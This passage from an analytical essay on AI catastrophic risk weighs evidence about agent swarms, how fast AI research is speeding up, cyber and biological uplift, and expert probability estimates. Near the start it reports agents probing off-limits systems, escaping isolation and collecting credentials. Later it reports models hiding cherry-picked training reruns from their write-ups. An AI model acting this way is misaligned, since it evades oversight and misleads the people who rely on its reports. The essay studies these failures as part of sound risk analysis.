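The incident best supports the claims about misalignment and containment, because both failures happened. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe off-limits systems and sent each other unauthorised messages more often as one training run progressed. That run contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, so more training of the same kind could make the problem worse. OpenAI is now teaching its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents, though it warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. It has also extended its monitoring to the training and testing of its stronger models whenever they use tools, but other developers may not do the same.

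It is less clear why a swarm would spread across the internet. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, which doesn't require millions of computers. But OpenAI also describes agents that dropped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Access is useful for almost any goal, so a swarm might keep acquiring it without intending harm.

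A bigger gap in the argument is the lack of evidence that the agents could have kept running after a shutdown. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12. A developer can stop such a swarm by switching it off. A persistent botnet would need agents that had moved to other machines, or malicious software that kept working without them. OpenAI's account describes no agent copying itself elsewhere.

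A hijacked computer may go on working normally for its owner, so losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars would require the swarm to disable things that people depend on, such as payment systems or hospitals, for a long time. The swarm could do this by accident. In early July, heavy agent traffic knocked out OpenAI's own package service.

If each of the six conditions had an even chance of holding and they were independent, all six would hold less than 2 percent of the time. The true figure could be much higher because the conditions are not independent. A model that is better at breaking into systems will probably also be better at escaping its sandbox and surviving a clean-up. Still, the calculation shows that even someone who accepts everything in the two accounts of July would have much left to establish before drawing the inference.

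The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts published in February, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for a loss of control, meaning a situation in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. It added that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The July incident doesn't contradict this, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents. However, the agents did coordinate and escape isolation, two abilities that a real loss of control might require.

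### How fast the models are improving

Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months depends on how quickly models gain the missing abilities. The most detailed evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

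The main public measurement of the acceleration in AI progress uses an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research explained perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

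If progress were twice as fast as before, Amodei's 6 to 12 months would bring as much of it as 12 to 24 months used to. If it were 1.3 times as fast, which METR said would not surprise it, they would bring about 8 to 16 months' worth. The difference matters a great deal to anyone preparing defences.

Outsiders can't fully check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate seems to have surprised the evaluators, which is a point in its favour. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

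Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. If methods used to account for half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

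Research depends on both labour and experiments, which need computing power. If the two contribute equally, output grows only with the square root of labour, so making methods improve two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

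The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output rather than half, the same reasoning would give roughly three to five times before the final adjustment. Cotra's larger conclusion, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, also assumes that each gain in speed helps produce the next one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

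Tests of AI working alone have had less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch compared their techniques with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

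Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not match it. Neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the original paper.

These findings conflict less with METR's than they first appear to, because METR measured how fast a company's skilled staff progressed with AI's help, while Epoch measured what AI could do without such people. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Epoch's experiment covered only one invention, so a different problem might have given a different result. Together, the studies make a large speed-up of human research credible, but they don't establish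 how soon AI could continue the research without humans.

Severity also depends on the kind of task. In a separate analysis of benchmark trends, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability had accelerated, but warned that it may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's own work. Breaking into a server is closer to the tasks on which progress has been fastest, because the attempt either works or fails and the model can try again. A long covert campaign against people who are fighting back is harder to score, so benchmarks are a weaker guide to how quickly models are learning to run one.

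Faster research is dangerous because it leaves less time between the first sign of an ability and its full development, though it is not itself a harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for accelerated research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Measurement may not keep up, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research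 are also getting harder to measure.

### Cyberattacks by people using AI

A human attacker doesn't need a misaligned model, because the attacker supplies the motive, picks the target and avoids the safeguards. Several of the conditions for a runaway swarm therefore no longer apply. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to soon match the abilities of those in the July incident.

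In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

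This is evidence of actual harm, which the other areas mostly lack, but it shows that the harm is broader more than that it is more severe. A thousand attacks that cost $1 million each do $1 billion of damage, but each is far below the single-incident threshold in California or New York. The centre's findings therefore strengthen the case for better everyday security much more than the case that AI will cause a catastrophe.

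They don't rule out a catastrophe either. The centre could only judge the attacks it knew about, and it is least likely to know about the best-hidden ones. Many organisations also neglect good practice, and faster attackers leave them less time to install fixes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used unreported flaws for which no fix existed. Good practice can still limit the damage in such a case, for example by ensuring that one compromised server does not give access to the others, but it can't always keep the attacker out.

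Bengio and colleagues were similarly unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. They found good evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations, and that AI could find real flaws in software. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities. But defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first.

### Trials of biological uplift

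In biology, unlike in cybersecurity, the evidence consists of tests, because nobody has documented a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. Some of these tests are controlled trials, which measure uplift by comparing a group given an AI model with a group that has only the internet.

Anthropic ran a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some of them could use a version of the model without its usual safeguards. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports average scores of 25 percent for people with only the internet and 63 percent for people with Opus 4, which is about two and a half times as high. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections because it could not rule out that they were needed. The trial scored only the written plans, so it did not test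 whether participants could carry them out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a larger effect in computer-based work. Novices attempted sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, and those who could use AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available.

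The advantage largely disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran with 153 novices between June and August 2025. The participants attempted tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the core of that process, which was 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance.

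Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial with so few successes can miss a real effect. The participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, though that difference also fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

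The trials' results are consistent with each other if AI is much better at supplying knowledge than practical skill. A novice can get a correct answer from a chatbot and still contaminate the sample. The null result is therefore good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, or about people who have months to practise.

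None of the trials tested the steps between a successful laboratory procedure and mass casualties. An attacker would still have to obtain dangerous material, produce enough of it, keep it effective, release it and avoid being caught. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suggests that these steps are hard. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody (Danzig and colleagues, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much these material barriers still hinder people who want such weapons, even though AI can now provide expert-level laboratory instructions.

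Researchers recruit novices because AI might greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, but it takes only one capable attacker to start a pandemic. Someone with graduate training already has much of the practical skill that the novices lacked, and may need help with only one or two difficult steps. An average across 153 beginners is weak evidence of how much AI would help that person.

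## How likely experts and risk models say large harms are

A laboratory trial measures one stage on the way to a pandemic. Estimating the probability of the whole path also requires judgments about factors that nobody can test, such as how many people would try to start one. The case for binding every developer depends on that probability being more than negligible.

Researchers estimate the likelihood of large harms from AI by surveying large groups of people or by building models that calculate an expected harm from many smaller estimates. Individual estimates of the chance of human extinction range from less than one in a million to 70 percent. The median expert on one panel thought an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does enormous financial damage was more likely than not.

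### What AI researchers answered

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in its survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results. Each participant got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent for the chance that AI advances would cause this, and also 5 percent for the chance that they would do so within 100 years. The median was 10 percent for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it.

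Those answers conflict. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so it can't be a more likely cause than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, and a habit of choosing round numbers may explain part of the gap. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. Other questions in the survey had a similar problem. The combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116.

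The estimate also depends on which average is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reports that the mean answer to the survey's first version was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median of 5 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Campaigners and sceptics can therefore quote different figures from the same survey, both accurate. Even so, 68 percent of the survey's participants thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

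One objection is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that the median was still 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the result, but it also means that many respondents had barely considered the subject. The Harvard study shows how much larger the bias can be when an audience selects itself, since the median attendee at that event on AI risk put the chance at between 40 and 60 percent before it began.

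AI Impacts says it doesn't know which outcomes the respondents had in mind. Some commented on dangers other than extinction, and a person who expects humans to lose power gradually could answer 5 percent without expecting anyone to die. The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

Some individuals have since given much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). This is his own judgement, not a finding by Anthropic. The same article gives estimates of about 50 percent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70 percent within three years from Marcus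 Williams of OpenAI if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates can't be averaged because each has a different deadline or condition.

### The 2022 tournament and its record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, wanted people to think for longer than the quarter of an hour a survey takes, and to argue with each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

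Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Even after months of discussion, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' median is imprecise because the group was small, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 10 percent. Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. Excluding the few who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

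The format of the question can matter even more than who answers it. AI Impacts describes a test reported by the tournament's organisers, in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the ordinary format. AI Impacts responds that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who have not. Even so, a shift that large suggests that some people have no settled probability in mind before they are asked.

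The tournament also included short-run questions, which can be scored sooner than forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, and domain experts gave 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 percent.

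The superforecasters could be wrong about how quickly AI will improve at mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But if they expected little danger because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. The most accurate participants held no distinctive view of the long-run dangers, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-run accuracy is so far little help in deciding whose view of those dangers to trust.

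Individual participants forecast much more accurately than members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a group's estimate to Hubinger's or any other individual's.

Another group's forecasts give some support to the more worried side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly right. Evidently, people can be very worried about AI and still judge its progress soberly, though predicting benchmark scores is very different from predicting a catastrophe.

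### Panels on harms short of extinction

Any harm threshold set in law is far below extinction. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about smaller harms, including an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. The public's estimate was 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

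The panel also estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. The estimates depended on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent. Forecasters on both sides thought that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some doubted that the death toll would get so high, because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

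Combining these into one probability requires knowing how likely rapid progress is, which the panel doesn't estimate. In an earlier wave, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first presented as a probability. The two are different, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after a critic objected to it in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement.

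*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports more alarming numbers from a larger study. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds of a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. If organisations and governments took no further precautions, the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks at least 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards in place, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

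"Catastrophe" in that study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to meet. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would just about reach it without killing anyone. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths also values a life at $100,000, while American regulators usually use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

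The 24 estimates can't be treated as separate dangers, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and six had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be about 89 percent, which few of the experts can have believed.

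The two panels' estimates are also hard to reconcile. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of a 50-death or $100 billion event by 2050 at 62 percent, and thought that if one happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance to a single category of risk, over a slightly shorter period, and mostly for a much greater harm. Their figures are means, which a few high answers can raise, and they include harms to institutions that the other panel did not count. Differences in the people surveyed and the questionnaires used may also explain part of the gap.

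### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Forecasts about a single mechanism are more useful because people can check some of the assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the chance of a deliberate or accidental human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline chance at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that increase of 1.2 percentage points would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

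The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25 percent. This fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if the law also required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The screening requirement would apply to DNA suppliers, so the forecast supports rules for both industries.

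Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. If the experts had meant their conditional forecasts literally, their estimate for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5 percent.

A later survey suggests that experts did not update that way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the views of 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts whom the institute consulted after August 2025. Their median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. The participants were not the same group, and some may not have known about o3's score. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "the risk would be 1.5 percent if X happened"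 as "the risk is 1.5 percent" once X has happened.

The same 77 people predicted the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to complete the core of building a virus, and 5.2 percent did. Virologists expected 40 percent, which was the furthest off, and superforecasters expected 16 percent, which was the closest. AI had reached the test score years before biology forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in the laboratory much less than they expected.

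Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result. The median risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and nearly half left their forecast unchanged. They did consider such trials relevant. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7 percent, roughly double. The risk would not rise fivefold, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. In the first round, even the middle half of the forecasts for the outbreak ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

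| Who answered | When | Harm | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3 percent |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38 percent |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2026 | Over 10 percent of humanity killed within five years | By 2100 | Median 2 percent with slow progress, 10 percent with rapid progress |
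| The same experts | 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62 percent |
| Experts in the Delphi study | 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | By 2030 | Mean 21.5 percent for the highest-rated risk |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | 2025 study | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | In 2028 | Median 0.3 percent |

### How a risk model reaches a number

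A quantitative risk model makes each assumption visible so that other people can dispute it, whereas a forecaster can answer "3 percent" without explaining why. The approach comes from engineering. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 1975 American nuclear regulators published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor disaster into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. The method suits AI less well than it suits reactors. Engineers can list most of the ways in which a reactor's parts fail, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses and can fail in ways that are hard to notice.

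Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI adapted the approach to AI in 2025. Their method has six steps:

1. Define a scenario: who attacks, what they attack and how.
2. Break the scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities without AI, to get a baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how a model with a given score changes each quantity.
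6. Combine the results across scenarios, including the uncertainty.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this method to compare the thresholds of different AI companies. For each type of attack, their formula for the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this once without AI and once with it. The difference is the harm that AI adds, or its marginal risk.

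#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals break into medium-sized companies and lock their files for ransom, and a developer is about to release a model that could help the criminals.

| Quantity | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts by each group in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40 percent | 50 percent |
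| Chance of then spreading through it | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| Chance of then locking the files in time | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Damage from each success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm in a year | $200 million | $1.2 billion |

Without the model, the criminals make 2,000 attempts. They must pass all three stages, so the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5 percent. That gives 100 successful attacks and $200 million of damage. With the model, they make 6,000 attempts, 10 percent succeed, and the damage is $1.2 billion. The model therefore adds $1 billion of damage a year.

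Experts use the benchmark at the second stage. Suppose the model took over a simulated company network in two runs out of ten, and experts who saw this raised their estimate of the chance of spreading from 25 to 40 percent. If nobody was defending the simulated network, the right estimate for a real one might be only 30 percent. The added harm would then be $700 million.

An error about people can change the estimate more than an error about the model. If each group still makes only 10 attempts a year, perhaps because it lacks staff to negotiate ransoms, the added harm falls from $1 billion to $400 million. Halving the attempts cuts the added harm by 60 percent because the baseline subtracted from the total stays the same. If instead each success does $20 million in damage, the added harm is $10 billion.

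None of those 600 attacks is a catastrophe. In a separate scenario, five groups each try once a year to disable a national payment system, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and $200 billion of damage if they succeed. The expected harm is also $1 billion a year. Police reports and insurance claims can correct an estimate of ordinary ransom attacks within a year or two, but the payment system attacks would succeed only once every two centuries on average, so experience would not correct the estimate in time to help anyone. If the true chance of success is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year, and if it is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion.

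#### Cyberattacks

The real model has the same structure but many more inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measure capability with a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Before 2026, no AI model had completed all the steps. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

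They prefer this test because the best models have not yet mastered it, outside experts accept it, and it resembles the harm in question. But ten runs give only a rough measurement, since two successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 56 percent. Models also do better when testers allow them more computation.

Under the central assumptions, offering the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. This estimate scales with the $500 billion baseline, so the baseline's confidence interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. The whole range is far above the $1 billion reference point that Anterola and colleagues take from California's law. On the central estimate, access would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of its public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion.

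Crossing that threshold would not meet California's single-incident definition of a catastrophic risk, because the model adds up a year of separate attacks. About 73 percent of the total comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, most of them small. The calculation also leaves out the harm that defensive AI could prevent. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The authors chose many of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of restricted access reduces the danger, and they describe the result as an illustration.

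Forecasters expect an effect on a broadly similar scale. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on its panel expects reported losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference covers only losses reported to one country's police, so it doesn't confirm the model's estimate. But the FBI publishes its figure every year, so people will be able to check the forecasts against it.

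#### Biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological attacks but declined to give a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is too little data to measure how often they are attempted, how likely they are to succeed or how much harm each success causes. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against. The benchmarks are also weaker, because models already score near the maximum on written tests of planning, and no accepted test covers the whole path from an idea to the release of a pathogen.

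If an attacker has to pass every stage in the model, the overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance of passing the hardest stage. Making the planning stage twice as easy can at most double the overall chance, which stays tiny if producing and spreading the agent remain nearly impossible. Alternative routes raise the chance of success. If there are two independent ways to obtain a pathogen and each works 10 percent of the time, an attacker who can try both will obtain it 19 percent of the time, so a model that includes only one route will understate the danger. Laboratory robots and AI tools for designing proteins may also weaken the physical barriers, so today's bottleneck could be temporary.

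*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. The increase in probability is close to what the institute's experts predicted, but this only weakly confirms the estimate, because the model relies partly on expert opinion. The scenario also assumes a lot of help from AI, given how little AI helped novices in the 2025 trial.

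### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They looked for three things that could justify such an estimate and found none.

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate how likely an event is. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Estimates differ depending on whether people compare AI to, for example, the species that humans have driven extinct or the inventions that people feared and survived. A deductive model could replace past cases by deriving predictions from theory. Astronomers can use physics to predict an asteroid's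 path without data on past impacts, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI more capable than people would do.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance each, and none of them happens. The chance of that outcome is 37 percent if the forecaster is right, and 99 percent if the true chance of each disaster is one in 10,000. Even 100 results would therefore do little to show that the estimates were 100 times too high. If a warning of extinction proved correct, nobody would be left to check it.

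The evidence since 2024 mostly supports critics of the extinction estimates. The forecasting tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, and changing the wording of questions affected the answers more than any argument did. Defenders of the estimates can point out that the medians of several groups fall between 0.4 and 5 percent, but people who lack the relevant evidence may agree because they have read the same work or share a sense of which numbers sound reasonable.

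Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, gives the main reply in the *FAQ*, writing that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". A government that lets companies release powerful models freely is betting that the danger is small, whether or not it puts a number on it. Grace adds that the survey refuted the belief that nobody working on AI worries about extinction. But Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they should usually lead to closer study instead of action on the exact figures.

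The reply is right that inaction is also a choice, but it doesn't follow that 5 percent, or any other survey result, is the number to use. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that every policy involves a judgement about uncertain risks and still prefer policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Their argument most weakens the case for burdensome policies that only a high probability of extinction could justify.

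Their three objections are weaker for smaller, more frequent harms. Ordinary cybercrime has a large reference class, a workable model and yearly statistics that forecasters can use to find mistakes. An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is rarer, but past accidents and attacks offer some guidance, and the panel's forecasts for it could prove right or wrong within a decade. Researchers can test individual stages of an epidemic and have already found errors in forecasts, but they can't observe the rate of attacks. The objections apply more strongly to loss of control, as they do to extinction. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that some early stages can happen, but not how often an escape would lead to disaster.

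The reply about inaction applies to all of these harms, but it is most useful where people can estimate costs. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. Anyone who rejects it purely on expected cost is assuming that the chance is below 0.2 percent. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak after the laboratory trial was also 0.2 percent, and the experts and forecasters had started with estimates above and below that figure.

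## How much precaution a small chance of catastrophe justifies

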